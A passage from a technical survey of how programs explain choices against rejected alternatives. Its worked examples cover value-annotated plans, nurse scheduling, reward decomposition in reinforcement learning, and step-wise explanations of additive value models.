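where the sum runs over the four values and S(v) includes the changes the meal would bring. Because of the square, a large shortfall counts for much more than a small one. A value that has already reached its target adds nothing to the sum, so someone who has had plenty of treats lately gains nothing on desire from another pizza.

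The numbers help produce the choice, so they can provide a real reason for it. Cranefield and colleagues report that the robot serves the frozen meal when all four values are equally important. We can explain from the table why it didn't serve toast. The frozen meal was 20 points better for health and 5 points better for desire, which outweighed being 6 points worse for wealth and 5 points worse for sustainability. When wealth overrides everything else, the robot serves toast. Cranefield and colleagues left generating explanations from the values to future work, and the 2021 coffee program did this with labels instead of numbers.

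To explain a choice like this, a program has to add up effects from different parts of the tree. At the point where the robot picks a meal, the only annotations are for desire: 20 points for pizza, 10 for the frozen meal and 5 for toast. The health effects come later, when the person eats, and most of the cost comes when the robot obtains or prepares the food. A program that compared only the annotations at the point of choice would find pizza best and could not explain why the robot chose the frozen meal. The coffee tree avoids this problem because each label describes a whole way of getting coffee.

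Annotations also let a listener check a choice. In another case that Cranefield and colleagues report, all four values have a target of 100 and equal salience, and their current levels are 110, 50, 80 and 20. The solver picks local pizza. But if these levels are in the same order as the table's columns, the formula gives about 9,521 for local pizza and 6,554 for the frozen meal, so the solver should have picked the frozen meal, which has the lower score. Perhaps the paper lists the levels in a different order. A listener told only that the robot preferred pizza could not have noticed the discrepancy.

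Cranefield and colleagues think that explanations based on values will help people predict an agent's behavior, because values are fairly stable and apply to many decisions. Someone who knows that health matters to the robot's user can expect health to affect both what the robot serves and whether it suggests walking to the shop.

### Explaining what blocked the foil

Two other systems from 2026 answer questions about a foil without generating valuings. One, described in Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan*, explains AgentSpeak programs using their plans and a log of what happened. The paper's example is a household robot that orders beer online when its owner expected it to get one from the fridge.

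To explain this, Ex-Plan first finds the plan that led the robot to order beer. It then looks for plans that include the foil, getting a beer from the fridge. If there are several, it picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the robot's plan. Next it lists the conditions that the foil's plan requires and the robot's plan doesn't, and searches the log backwards for the last event that made each one false. In this case, Ex-Plan reports that the robot had dropped its belief that there was beer in the fridge.

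Davies and Esfandiari point out that Winikoff's method would also lead to the conclusion that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan adds when and how the robot's belief changed, without using a preference. This helps someone who wants to know where the robot's behaviour departed from what they expected.

Sometimes, however, a programmer has written a preference into the conditions. Davies and Esfandiari also describe a cleaning robot that skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen. The plan for cleaning the dining room requires that the room not have heavy foot traffic, so Ex-Plan explains that the robot received a report of heavy traffic. Cleaning the dining room may still have been possible, but someone judged it better to clean elsewhere when a room is busy and wrote that judgement as a condition. The explanation therefore presents the crowd as an obstacle and leaves out the preference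 behind the condition. The coffee program would do the same if its designers had put "the coffee is good" among the conditions for using the kitchen.

Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that Ex-Plan can't always explain why an agent preferred one available plan to another. Suppose Jo has both a staff card and money, goes to the shop, and Ann asks why he didn't use the kitchen. The kitchen plan requires a staff card, and he had one, so no event blocked it. Answering her would require the agent's platform to record why it selected the shop plan, for example because of a priority or the order of the plans.

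### Explaining what the foil would have cost

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) handles open foils by making the agent take the foil and checking what goes wrong. The agent schedules hospital nurses according to twenty policies and incurs a penalty whenever it breaks one. Eighteen of the policies record particular nurses' preferences, such as a shift or day off.

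Overriding a nurse's preference adds three points to the penalty, and so does giving a nurse two days off that aren't consecutive. Understaffing a shift adds five points plus one for each missing nurse. If a night shift needs three nurses and has only one, that adds seven points, more than the six for overriding two nurses' preferences.

A nurse named Zelda prefers the day shift and wants her first day off each week to be a Saturday. A user asks why she was off on Saturday 3 February 2024. The program adds a rule that she can't be off that day and runs the scheduler again. The new schedule gets a three-point penalty because it gives her a different first day off. The explanation is therefore that if she had not been off that day, the schedule would have violated her preference for Saturday as her first day off.

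This is a preference-based explanation, even though the agent never says "I preferred", because it compares the schedule with a foil and shows how the foil would have been worse. The preference it cites was in the program before the agent made the schedule, so the program didn't infer it from the choice. But the preference is Zelda's. The agent's own standard is the penalty score, and the explanation doesn't include the number of points.

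The original schedule broke no policies, so every penalty in the new one counts against the foil. If the hospital had too few nurses to satisfy every policy, listing only the foil's violations could mislead the user, because the original schedule might violate just as many. The program would then have to compare the penalties of both schedules to explain the choice.

The method is less convincing for Howard, a nurse with no recorded preferences. The user asks why he didn't get the day shift on 8 February. When the program forces that assignment, the scheduler gets stuck in a very large search. The program therefore stops the search if five seconds pass without a new schedule, and uses the latest one found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, works the night shift although she prefers days, and the program gives her preference as the reason.

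Merhout and Inclezan say that the choice of Yanni was arbitrary, since another schedule might have overridden someone else's preference. The program adds a note that other schedules may violate different policies. But its explanation also includes the claim that every schedule with Howard on the day shift would violate some policy. A search that stopped early can't establish this, because the program might have missed a schedule with no violations.

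## Saying in what respect the rejected option was worse

To report how a rejected option fell short, a program has to know what each attribute contributed to the choice. In the additive value functions that Klein proposed, these contributions are already separate. The value of an option x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is how well x does on attribute i, usually from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute.

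Suppose Jo gives quality a weight of 0.6, price 0.3 and distance 0.1. The shop scores 1 on quality and 0 on price and distance, while the kitchen scores 0 on quality and 1 on price and distance. The shop's value is therefore 0.6 and the kitchen's is 0.4, so Jo goes to the shop.

To explain this, a program can subtract the kitchen's contributions from the shop's. The shop is 0.6 better on quality, 0.3 worse on price and 0.1 worse on distance. Price and distance are cons, and quality is a pro, an attribute on which the chosen option is better than the foil. Jo prefers the shop because the pro is larger than the two cons together. If the two places were equally far away, distance would be neutral and the program could leave it out of the explanation.

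Preferences fit an additive function only under certain conditions. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) lists preferential independence among them. Under preferential independence, when two options have the same levels on some attributes, those levels don't affect which option the person prefers.

*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) gives an example in which the same feature can be a pro or a con, depending on an option's other features. Four features are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, but an option with all of the first three loses 10 points. Adding the first feature to an option with only the fourth raises its value from 4 to 5. Adding it to an option with only the second and third lowers its value from 5 to −4. A program therefore has to mention the combination of features to explain why the first one is a pro or a con.

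### Why "0.7 on price" means nothing alone

A program could also report each option's score on each attribute, such as "0.7 on price". Ouerdane (2026) gives this example in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models* and explains that nobody can interpret the number by itself, because the scale's origin and unit are arbitrary.

Suppose free coffee scores 1 on price and the score falls steadily to 0 at the highest price Jo considers. If that price is $5, a score of 0.7 means $1.50. If he adds a café that charges $10 to his list, the same score means $3.

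Adding the café also changes the weights. If a dollar matters as much to Jo as before, the weight of price has to double from 0.3 to 0.6, because the scale now covers twice as many dollars. Price then has the same weight as quality, although Jo's preferences haven't changed. A listener who hears only the weights could easily conclude that Jo has become more careful with money.

The differences between options are more stable. With the new scale, the shop is still 0.3 worse than the kitchen on price. Even this number depends on the unit, since Jo could multiply all his weights by 100 without changing any choice. But in any unit, the shop's disadvantage on price is half as large as its advantage on quality. A program can therefore explain Jo's choice by comparing the differences with each other.

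Ouerdane adds that people tend to compare options directly on each attribute, whereas the model computes a total for each option and then compares the totals.

### One choice explained in three ways

An example from Ouerdane's talk has seven attributes, each of which an option either satisfies or doesn't:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 128 | 126 | 77 | 59 | 52 | 41 | 37 |
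| Chosen option | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rejected option | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

An explanation can disclose both scores, which are 77 + 59 + 52 + 41 + 37 = 266 for the chosen option and 128 + 59 = 187 for the rejected one. (Ouerdane's slide gives the first sum as 276, which doesn't affect the choice.) It can omit b and d as neutral, because neither option satisfies b and both satisfy d. This leaves c, e, f and g as pros, worth 207, against a as the only con, worth 128. A listener can check every step, but she has to follow the arithmetic and accept weights that may mean little to her.

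**Giving the smallest change that reverses the choice.** If the rejected option had satisfied b, it would have scored 313 and won. No other single change would have been enough. If it had satisfied c, for example, it would have scored 264 and lost by 2 points. This explanation is useful to someone who wants to improve the rejected option. But b played no part in the actual comparison, so the listener doesn't learn what the chosen option's advantages were.

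**Giving pros that are enough however the options compare on the omitted attributes.** The pros c, e and f are enough once the listener knows that b and d are neutral. These three pros are worth 170 together, and a and g are worth 165, so the chosen option would win even if both a and g counted against it. No other three pros would be enough, because the next best set, c, e and g, is worth 166, against 169 for a and f. The listener can be sure that the chosen option wins without knowing how the options compare on a or g. However, she isn't told that it was worse on a, which may be what prompted her question.

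Ouerdane's preferred method, a step-by-step proof made of simpler comparisons, avoids stating weights at all.

### Dividing expected reward into types

A program that learns by reinforcement usually has a single estimate for each action instead of a list of weighted attributes. This estimate, Q(s, a), is the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. As with the fruit-collecting agent, this total alone doesn't explain much.

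If the designer labels each reward with a type c, such as "lightning", the agent can learn a separate estimate for each type. The estimates add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

The types can then serve as attributes. To compare a chosen action a₁ with a foil a₂, the program computes a difference for each type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) call the list of these differences a reward difference explanation. It gives the pros and cons in expected future reward. Erwig and colleagues had introduced it for their agent, which had nine reward types, one for lightning and one for each place where fruit grew.

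With nine types, a full list of differences is already long. Both papers therefore use a minimal sufficient explanation, the fewest pros that outweigh all the cons. When Erwig and colleagues' agent moved right instead of up, the cons added up to 0.20. The pros from three of the fruits added up to 0.22, so the explanation could leave out the other pros.

The 2019 version has two parts. First, the program adds up the sizes of all the cons:

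d = Σ |Δ_c|, over the types with Δ_c < 0.

The positive part, MSX+, is the smallest set of pros whose sum is greater than d. The program can find it by adding pros from the largest down until they exceed d. (The formula in the 2018 paper uses the negative sum of the cons instead of its size, so even an empty set would pass.)

The negative part, MSX−, answers a follow-up question: which disadvantages made all those pros necessary? The program removes the smallest pro from MSX+ and adds up the rest:

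v = (sum of the pros in MSX+) − (smallest pro in MSX+).

MSX− is the smallest set of cons whose total size is greater than v. Without its smallest pro, MSX+ could not outweigh even these cons.

The same method works on Ouerdane's weights. The only con is a, so d is 128. The largest pro, c, is worth only 77, but adding e brings the total to 129, so MSX+ contains c and e. Removing e leaves v = 77, and a is larger than that, so MSX− contains a. The explanation is that c and e together outweigh a.

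This explanation is shorter than the set of pros with a guarantee, and it includes the con. But it relies on the omitted attributes f and g being pros or neutral. If both counted against the chosen option, the cons would add up to 206 and the other option would win. The explanation also makes the choice seem closer than it was, because the pros it lists outweigh the con by 1 point, while the chosen option won by 79.

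Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a stricter definition in 2009, which assumes that every reason left out of the explanation has its lowest possible value, much like the guarantee that selects c, e and f. Juozapaitis and colleagues decided not to follow it, arguing that it leads to longer explanations and that an agent's preference rests on the disadvantages it actually predicted. If Ann asks why the agent chose as it did, c, e and a are the better answer, but the stricter set is more useful if she doubts the agent's estimates for the other attributes.

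A foil is dominated when it is no better on any type and worse on at least one. The chosen option then has no cons to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both parts of the explanation are empty. But taken literally, their formula would still select one pro, because the sum of an empty set is 0, which isn't greater than d = 0. It makes sense to name that pro, since a listener who asks what was wrong with the foil needs at least one respect in which it was worse.

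### When the estimates do not fit together

The differences explain a choice only if every estimate describes what the agent will go on to do. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, a 2017 method for faster learning, does not meet this condition. It learns a separate estimate for each type, and each estimate assumes that after the next step the agent will act to maximize that type alone, so the agent adds up estimates that assume different plans.

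Juozapaitis and colleagues give an example from a grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. An agent trained this way stands directly below a treasure worth 15 points. Instead of moving up to take it, the agent keeps moving right into a wall until the game ends. Taking the treasure would end the game. After any other move, the gold estimate assumes that the agent will collect gold, and the treasure estimate assumes that it will come back for the treasure, but it does neither. If someone asked why the agent didn't move up, the program's explanation would be an advantage in gold that the agent never obtains.

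A second method, based on the SARSA learning algorithm, has a milder problem. Its estimates all assume the same behaviour, but that behaviour includes the random moves the agent makes in training. People usually turn these moves off after training, so the explanations can describe risks that the agent no longer takes. Reducing the random moves during training isn't a good solution, because the agent needs to try the foils (the inferior actions it would otherwise reject) to learn what they lead to.

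To solve this, Juozapaitis and colleagues choose the next action by the total and then update every type's estimate assuming the agent takes that action. They prove that these estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy when the agent keeps them in a table. In the grid, a version with a simple neural network came close to the true values for each type, while the Hybrid Reward Architecture's estimates remained far off.

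Even consistent estimates can show that an agent chose for reasons its designers didn't intend. Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents to land a rocket in a simulator. The agent landed safely, and near the landing pad the danger of crashing should have mattered most to its choices. But the minimal explanation consisted mainly of rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, which designers had added as hints to help the agent learn.

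### Later work on learned agents

The 2019 method requires designers to change how the agent learns and works only for agents that estimate the value of each action. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) removes both restrictions. It leaves a trained controller unchanged, runs it on recorded network conditions, and trains a separate program to predict the future reward of each type. Some runs begin with an exploratory action so that the program also learns about actions the controller would reject.

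One controller explained with CrystalBox chooses the quality of streamed video. It gains reward for high quality and loses reward for changing the quality or stalling (pausing to load). It chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another with a similar recent history. A standard method that lists the most influential inputs gave much the same list for both choices. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling in the first situation but not in the second, which explains the difference.

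Patel and colleagues tested the predictions on network recordings they had held back. CrystalBox made smaller errors than two methods based on sampling possible futures, both for the controller's own actions and for alternatives. The researchers also trained the controller and the explainer together. Giving more weight to the explainer made the controller worse without improving the explainer, while giving more weight to the controller made the explainer worse.

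Patel and colleagues summarize why a controller lowered the video quality by reporting the type with the largest absolute difference between the two actions. This is risky as a general rule because the largest difference can count against the chosen option, as the one on a does with Ouerdane's weights. A program that follows the rule needs to check that the type it reports is a pro.

Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, also found that dividing the reward can harm an agent. They compared ways of training the part of a trading agent that estimates future value, keeping the overall objective the same. Agents trained on separate reward components did worse than agents trained on the total on two measures of risk, including drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its peak. This is a reason to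 prefer explainers like CrystalBox that leave the agent unchanged, although the reasons a separately trained explainer gives may not be the agent's own.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, break expected reward down by time as well as by type. Their example is a taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping the passenger off. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. In one situation, the taxi moves south to fetch the passenger instead of east to refuel first, even though traffic has about a 50% chance of making it run out of fuel at the sixth step. Both routes carry a similar risk of running out of fuel, only at different times, so the choice is less reckless than an observer might think. Going south is better because the taxi earns its points sooner and loses fewer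 points to moving and refuelling.

Ruggeri and colleagues describe their predictions as accurate, and the average errors are very small, but some errors are large. Depending on the event, the largest error in a predicted probability was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the taxi would choose, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it would reject. Explanations that contrast the chosen action with a rejected one depend on predictions about the rejected action, so some of them could be badly wrong.

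*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide the reward. The model reads the code for the original reward function, identifies meaningful components and rewrites the code to return each one separately. A simulation then shows what each component would yield, and a language model explains the result in words. Designers then don't have to do the labelling, but the components depend on how a language model interpreted the code. Designers can easily check whether the components still add up to the original reward.

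When a program has separate components, a listener may ask what would happen if one mattered less. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) shows why that is hard to answer. It values a footballer's action by multiplying expected features of later play, such as shots, by weights. Changing the weights afterwards changes the values, but the expected features still describe how the players in the data behaved. Players with different priorities would also have made different later moves. The paper therefore treats such changes only as a test of how sensitive the values are to the weights.

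Other systems, such as the reward models that score language models' responses, give a single score with no components. *RewardExplainer* (2026) grades explanations of these scores partly by whether the reasons separate a target response from a foil. A reason loses marks if it gets the direction of the difference wrong, or if it also applies to the foil, just as d drops out of Ouerdane's example because both options satisfy it. However, an explanation could pass both tests by citing a real difference that had no effect on the score.

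### When one attribute decides

Jo may rank attributes in a strict priority order instead of weighing them. He would then compare places on quality first, on price only when quality is equal, and on distance only when price is equal too. The first attribute on which two places differ decides between them. *Explaining Qualitative Preference Models* (Visser, Hindriks and Jonker, 2012) proposes citing this attribute as the explanation.

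If quality decides, then "the shop's coffee is better" explains Jo's choice completely. Price and distance are still cons, but they couldn't have changed the result however large they were. This explanation requires no numbers, and nobody has to decide how many pros to include. Visser and colleagues think the deciding attribute is also the natural thing to cite, though they offer this as an intuition, not a finding about listeners.

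Their method also works when a person has only partly ordered the attributes. Suppose Jo hasn't decided whether quality or price comes first. The shop is better on quality and the kitchen is cheaper, so neither is preferred, and the explanation must cite both attributes. An additive value function can't represent this, because it always ranks one option higher or ties them.

Attributes can also have equal priority, in which case the option that satisfies more of them is preferred. In one of Visser and colleagues' examples, the preferred option satisfies three goals out of four. The other satisfies two, including one that the preferred option also satisfies. The explanation lists the two goals that only the preferred option satisfies and leaves out the one that only the other option satisfies, so a listener isn't told that the preferred option had a con.

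Visser and colleagues also use explanations to correct a program's model of its user. Suppose Jo says he prefers the shop because of its coffee, but the program has recorded that price matters most to him. The program asks him about price. He might reply that the two prices are equal, that quality matters more than price, or that he doesn't care about price. Each answer leads to a different correction, and his preference alone wouldn't have been enough to determine which one to make.

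A single deciding attribute can't explain a choice in which several small advantages outweigh a large one, as in Ouerdane's example. If the order of the weights were a strict priority order, attribute a would determine the choice, because it comes first and the options differ on it. The option that satisfies a would then beat the one that the additive function chose. No single attribute can explain the additive choice, since even c, the largest pro, is worth only 77 against 128.

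Weights can produce the same choices as a strict priority order, but only if they fall steeply enough. With seven attributes that an option either satisfies or doesn't, weights of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 work because each is greater than the sum of all those below it. The deciding attribute would then outweigh all the cons combined, and the minimal sufficient explanation would contain exactly one pro.

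Even without such steep weights, a single pro decides many additive choices. Erwig and colleagues compared pairs of actions in their fruit-collecting game, and in the vast majority of cases a single type of reward outweighed all the cons. A program that adds up contributions should check that one attribute outweighs all the cons in the choice it is explaining before citing only that attribute.

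## Splitting one complicated comparison into simple ones

Benjamin Franklin advised Joseph Priestley to make difficult decisions by writing the pros and cons in two columns and crossing out groups of equal weight. A program can explain a choice in a similar way when no single attribute decides it. It replaces the comparison of totals with a few small comparisons that a listener can judge one at a time and that together imply the chosen option is better.

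Additive value functions have two properties that let a program join small comparisons into a proof. First, because of preferential independence, the program can ignore any attribute on which two options have the same level. People often call this "everything else being equal". Second, preferences are transitive, so if x is at least as good as some real or imaginary option z, and z is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y.

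Even swaps, a decision method that Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa published in 1998, splits a complicated comparison into simple ones. The person changes an option on one attribute and says what change on another attribute would exactly make up for it. They repeat this until one option is better on every attribute that still differs. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2017) adapts the idea to explain a choice after it has been made. In this version, each step only has to lead to an option that is no better than the last, so the changes don't have to balance exactly.

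### Two candidates and seven subjects

People sometimes think that recommendations from an additive model are self-evident. Ouerdane, in *Designing and computing explanations for comparisons inferred from an additive value model*, disagrees and argues that users need an explanation to understand them fully. In an example from her 2026 talk, a model ranks one medical candidate above another on the basis of marks in seven subjects:

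| | Anatomy | Biology | Chemistry | Diagnosis | Epidemiology | Forensic pathology | Genetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred candidate | 74 | 89 | 74 | 81 | 68 | 84 | 79 |
| Other candidate | 74 | 71 | 84 | 91 | 77 | 76 | 73 |
| Weight | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Weighted difference | 0 | +126 | −70 | −60 | −54 | +40 | +36 |

The totals are 3,521 and 3,503, so the preferred candidate wins by 18 points. The three pros add up to 202 and the three cons to 184.

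A minimal sufficient explanation doesn't shorten this comparison. Biology and forensic pathology add up to only 166, so the program has to include genetics as well. All three cons are also necessary to show why all three pros are needed. The listener gets a list of every subject in which the candidates differ and still has to check that the pros outweigh the cons.

The simplest way to split the comparison is with preference swaps, each of which sets one pro against one con. For example, the higher mark in biology outweighs the lower mark in diagnosis, by 126 points to 60. But swaps alone can't explain this choice, because the other pros, forensic pathology and genetics, are each too small to outweigh even the smallest con, epidemiology, at 54 points. Only biology can outweigh a con by itself, which leaves two cons unexplained.

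A badly written program might use biology three times, since it outweighs each of the cons separately. All three swaps would be true, but together they wouldn't prove that the winning candidate was better. They would still be true if the candidates had tied in forensic pathology and genetics, and then the other candidate would have won by 58 points.

The program therefore needs larger trade-offs, with one pro against several cons or several pros against one con. Biology covers diagnosis and epidemiology together, by 126 points to 114. Forensic pathology and genetics together cover chemistry, by 76 points to 70. In words, the explanation is:

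- Everything else being equal, scoring 89 instead of 71 in biology more than makes up for scoring 81 instead of 91 in diagnosis and 68 instead of 77 in epidemiology.
- Scoring 84 instead of 76 in forensic pathology and 79 instead of 73 in genetics together make up for scoring 74 instead of 84 in chemistry.

Ouerdane calls a set of trade-offs a covering explanation if every con of the chosen option appears, no attribute appears twice, and the pros in each trade-off are worth at least as much as the cons. Some pros may be left over, since an extra advantage can only help the chosen option.

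The two statements are enough because they can be linked through an imaginary third candidate, who has the other candidate's marks in chemistry, forensic pathology and genetics, and the preferred candidate's marks in everything else. This imaginary candidate scores 3,515. The preferred candidate beats the imaginary one by 6 points because of the trade-off involving chemistry, and the imaginary candidate beats the other real one by 12 points because of the trade-off involving biology. By transitivity, the preferred candidate beats the other real candidate, by the original 18 points (6 + 12).

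In another covering explanation, biology covers chemistry and epidemiology, by 126 points to 124, and forensic pathology and genetics cover diagnosis, by 76 to 60. Both explanations have two steps, so a program that only minimizes the number of steps could give either. The first is probably safer, because a listener with only a rough idea of the weights has more reason to doubt a step that holds by 2 points than one that holds by 6.

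The explanation contains no weights, but the listener may still need them. In the first step, the preferred candidate gains 18 marks in biology and loses 19 across diagnosis and epidemiology. The step holds only because each mark has a weight of 7 in biology and 6 in the other two subjects. A listener who assumes that all subjects count equally would have good reason to reject the step.

She would at least know where she disagrees with the model. With just the two totals, she could only accept or reject the result. Ouerdane wants listeners to be able to dispute a step, dispute the conclusion, or question the rule that joins the steps. For example, an examiner might question whether the scores should be added up at all, because she thinks a doctor weak in both diagnosis and epidemiology is worse than the two separate shortfalls suggest.

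### How much a single step can hold

Ouerdane rates each kind of step by how much effort the listener needs to follow it. A step with a pro and no con needs none, because the listener only has to accept that more of a good thing is better. The effort is light for a swap and moderate for a trade-off with several attributes on one side. It is high for a step with two pros against two cons, because the listener has to compare the strengths of several preferences at once. The exam explanation uses only moderate steps. Jo's choice of the shop over the kitchen is already a single moderate step, since quality outweighs price and distance together, and splitting it further would not help.

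These ratings are plausible, but they are the designers' own judgements. In their work on swaps, Belahcene and colleagues left testing such explanations on people to later research.

Sometimes a program can make the steps more convincing by bringing in a neutral attribute. In Ouerdane's earlier example with seven yes-or-no attributes, the pros c and e outweigh the only con, a, by a single point. Ouerdane also gives a version with wider margins that uses d, an attribute that both options satisfy. First c and d outweigh a by 136 to 128, and then e, f and g outweigh d by 130 to 59. However, the listener has to think about an attribute on which the options don't differ, and Ouerdane's own principle of relevance allows an explanation to leave such attributes out.

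### Finding the steps

If the program uses only swaps, finding them is what computer scientists call a matching problem, which can be solved quickly. The program lists the pros from largest to smallest, does the same with the cons, and pairs them off in order. If every con is no larger than the pro it is paired with, the pairs are an explanation. Otherwise, no set of swaps will work. In the exam example, biology (126) outweighs chemistry (70), but forensic pathology (40) doesn't outweigh diagnosis (60).

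Finding a covering explanation becomes much harder once a step may contain two pros or two cons. Ouerdane and her colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is then NP-complete, so a program can quickly check a proposed explanation, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses an NP-complete puzzle in which a solver has to sort three lists of numbers into triples with equal sums. Similarly, the program has to group the pros and cons without using a pro in one group that another group needs.

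The group solves the problem with integer linear programming. For each pair of a pro and a con, a variable equals 1 if the two belong to the same step and 0 if they don't. The rules of a covering explanation become linear constraints on these variables, and a solver looks for the values that satisfy them with the fewest steps. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary cases seem manageable. Ouerdane's chart of solving times covers comparisons on up to 40 attributes, and its time scale ends at 0.4 seconds.

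Some choices have no covering explanation made of these steps. Suppose an option has two pros worth 50 points each and three cons worth 33 points each, so it wins by 100 points to 99. Neither pro can cover two cons, and if the program uses both pros against one con, it has nothing left for the other two. The only valid step is therefore the whole comparison. *Step-wise Explanations for the Additive Model*, an earlier working paper by Amoussou, Ouerdane and others, acknowledges that insisting on simple steps leaves some choices unexplained.

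Such cases seem to be uncommon. Ouerdane reports results from a 2026 article by Amoussou and others in the *European Journal of Operational Research*. When the program could group either pros or cons, it explained more than 90% of comparisons in synthetic data, and the share seemed to approach 100%. It also explained more than 99% of comparisons made by a model trained on breast cancer data. These figures measure how often an explanation exists, not whether it is short or clear to a reader.

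The cancer model is a logistic regression, which adds up nine weighted measurements of a tissue sample to estimate how likely a tumour is to be malignant. In Ouerdane's example, the program explains why one sample scored higher than another in three steps:

- A value 5 units higher for bare nuclei (worth 1.76) outweighs values that are 6 lower for uniformity of cell size, 3 lower for marginal adhesion and 1 lower for the size of single epithelial cells (1.62 together).
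- A value 5 units higher for clump thickness (2.08) outweighs one that is 7 lower for uniformity of cell shape (1.73).
- A value 1 unit higher for bland chromatin (0.30) outweighs one that is 1 lower for normal nucleoli (0.19).

The higher-scoring sample also had a slightly higher value for mitoses, which the explanation doesn't need.

Ouerdane's slide describes the sample with the higher score as more likely to be benign. But all nine weights are positive, so if the score measures malignancy, as the model's stated goal suggests, that sample should be more likely to be malignant. The slide may reverse the scale or contain a mistake. The three steps are correct either way, because they only prove that one score is higher than the other, and someone still has to interpret the score correctly.

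The example also shows that step-wise explanations are less natural for predictions than for preferences. An examiner may have a view on whether biology makes up for diagnosis, but a doctor is unlikely to have one on whether 5 units of bare nuclei outweigh 6 units of cell size, 3 of adhesion and 1 of epithelial cell size. The comparison was split so that each step could be judged from experience, and here the doctor could only check the arithmetic.

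### When the weights are only partly known

So far, the weight of every attribute has been known. People usually find it easier to compare a few options than to state weights, and their comparisons may fit many sets of weights. A cautious program draws only the conclusions that hold for all of them. A person necessarily prefers x to y if every additive value function that fits what the person has said ranks x at least as high as y.

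Ouerdane gives an example with hotels, seven of which matter here:

| Hotel | Low tourist tax | Breakfast | Close to city | Wifi | Pool | Sports hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| d | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| e | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| f | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| g | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| h | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
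| i | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

A traveller says that g is at least as good as f, e as f, h as i, and g as h. It follows that she necessarily prefers g to d, although she has never compared them. The pros of g are wifi and a pool, and its cons are a high tax and no breakfast.

The program can explain this with two swaps. Hotels g and f differ only in that g has wifi and f has a low tax, so by preferring g she showed that wifi matters at least as much to her as a low tax. She also ranked g at least as high as h, and h at least as high as i, so by transitivity she ranks g at least as high as i. Hotels g and i differ only in that g has a pool and i serves breakfast, so a pool matters at least as much to her as breakfast. The explanation is that she prefers a pool to breakfast and wifi to a low tax. Both parts follow from her stated preferences, and the program didn't have to estimate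 any weights.

She also necessarily prefers g to a, but swaps can't explain why. The pros are wifi and being close to the city, and the cons are again the tax and breakfast. Wifi covers the tax, so closeness would have to cover breakfast. Her statements don't settle whether it does, because they would fit someone who gives 3 points to wifi, 2 each to breakfast, the pool and the sports hall, and 1 each to closeness and a low tax. That person prefers g to a but cares more about breakfast than about closeness. Pairing them the other way doesn't help, since her statements also leave open whether closeness matters more than a low tax.

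We can still prove the conclusion by adding up her statements and cancelling what appears on both sides:

- From e and f: breakfast + wifi ≥ pool + sports hall.
- From h and i: low tax + pool ≥ closeness + sports hall.
- From g and h, counted twice: 2 × (closeness + sports hall) ≥ 2 × (low tax + breakfast).

After cancelling, what remains is wifi + closeness ≥ low tax + breakfast, which is the preference for g over a.

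*Comparing Options with Argument Schemes Powered by Cancellation* (2019) proves that this kind of cancelling leads to all the necessary preferences and no others. Cancelling therefore works where swaps fail, as it does for hotels g and a. But to follow the proof for these hotels, the traveller would have to count one of her own statements twice and keep track of six attributes at once, so she may find the proof harder to accept than its conclusion. A program can quickly decide whether a conclusion follows, but finding the shortest explanation is NP-complete.

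Belahcene and colleagues showed that when the weights are only partly known, there is no limit to how long a chain of swaps can get, even with just three attributes. In their proof, the person has compared only one-point changes. She has said that, starting from one particular level, gaining a point on the first attribute doesn't make up for losing a point on the second. From the next level, she has said the same about the first and third attributes, and her comparisons keep alternating this way. The program needs 100 swaps to show that she prefers an option with scores (0, 0, 0) to one with scores (100, −50, −50). It can't combine them into larger swaps because she hasn't compared any larger changes.

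The chains are much shorter if her comparisons use only two levels of each attribute, as they do when every attribute is a yes-or-no question. Each swap then uses up one pro and one con, so n attributes allow at most n/2 swaps. Belahcene and colleagues prove that if an explanation by swaps exists, it needs no more than n/2 + 2 steps, with n/2 rounded down. The two extra steps allow for advantages that the swaps don't use. With six attributes, as in the hotel example, the limit is five steps. They also prove that swaps can explain every necessary preference if each of the person's statements compares only two attributes. Three of the traveller's four statements involved four attributes, so this guarantee didn't apply to her.

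The attributes may have more than two levels. In another of their examples, someone compares two offices. The one she prefers is 45 minutes away, has no gym, measures 450 m² and costs €5,000. The other is 15 minutes away, has a gym, measures 180 m² and costs €12,500. Her earlier comparisons involved only commutes of 15 or 50 minutes and sizes of 200 or 400 m². The program therefore treats the 45-minute commute as 50 minutes and the 180 m² as 200, so that any error counts against the preferred office. It finds that the lower cost makes up for the longer commute, and the extra space for the missing gym.

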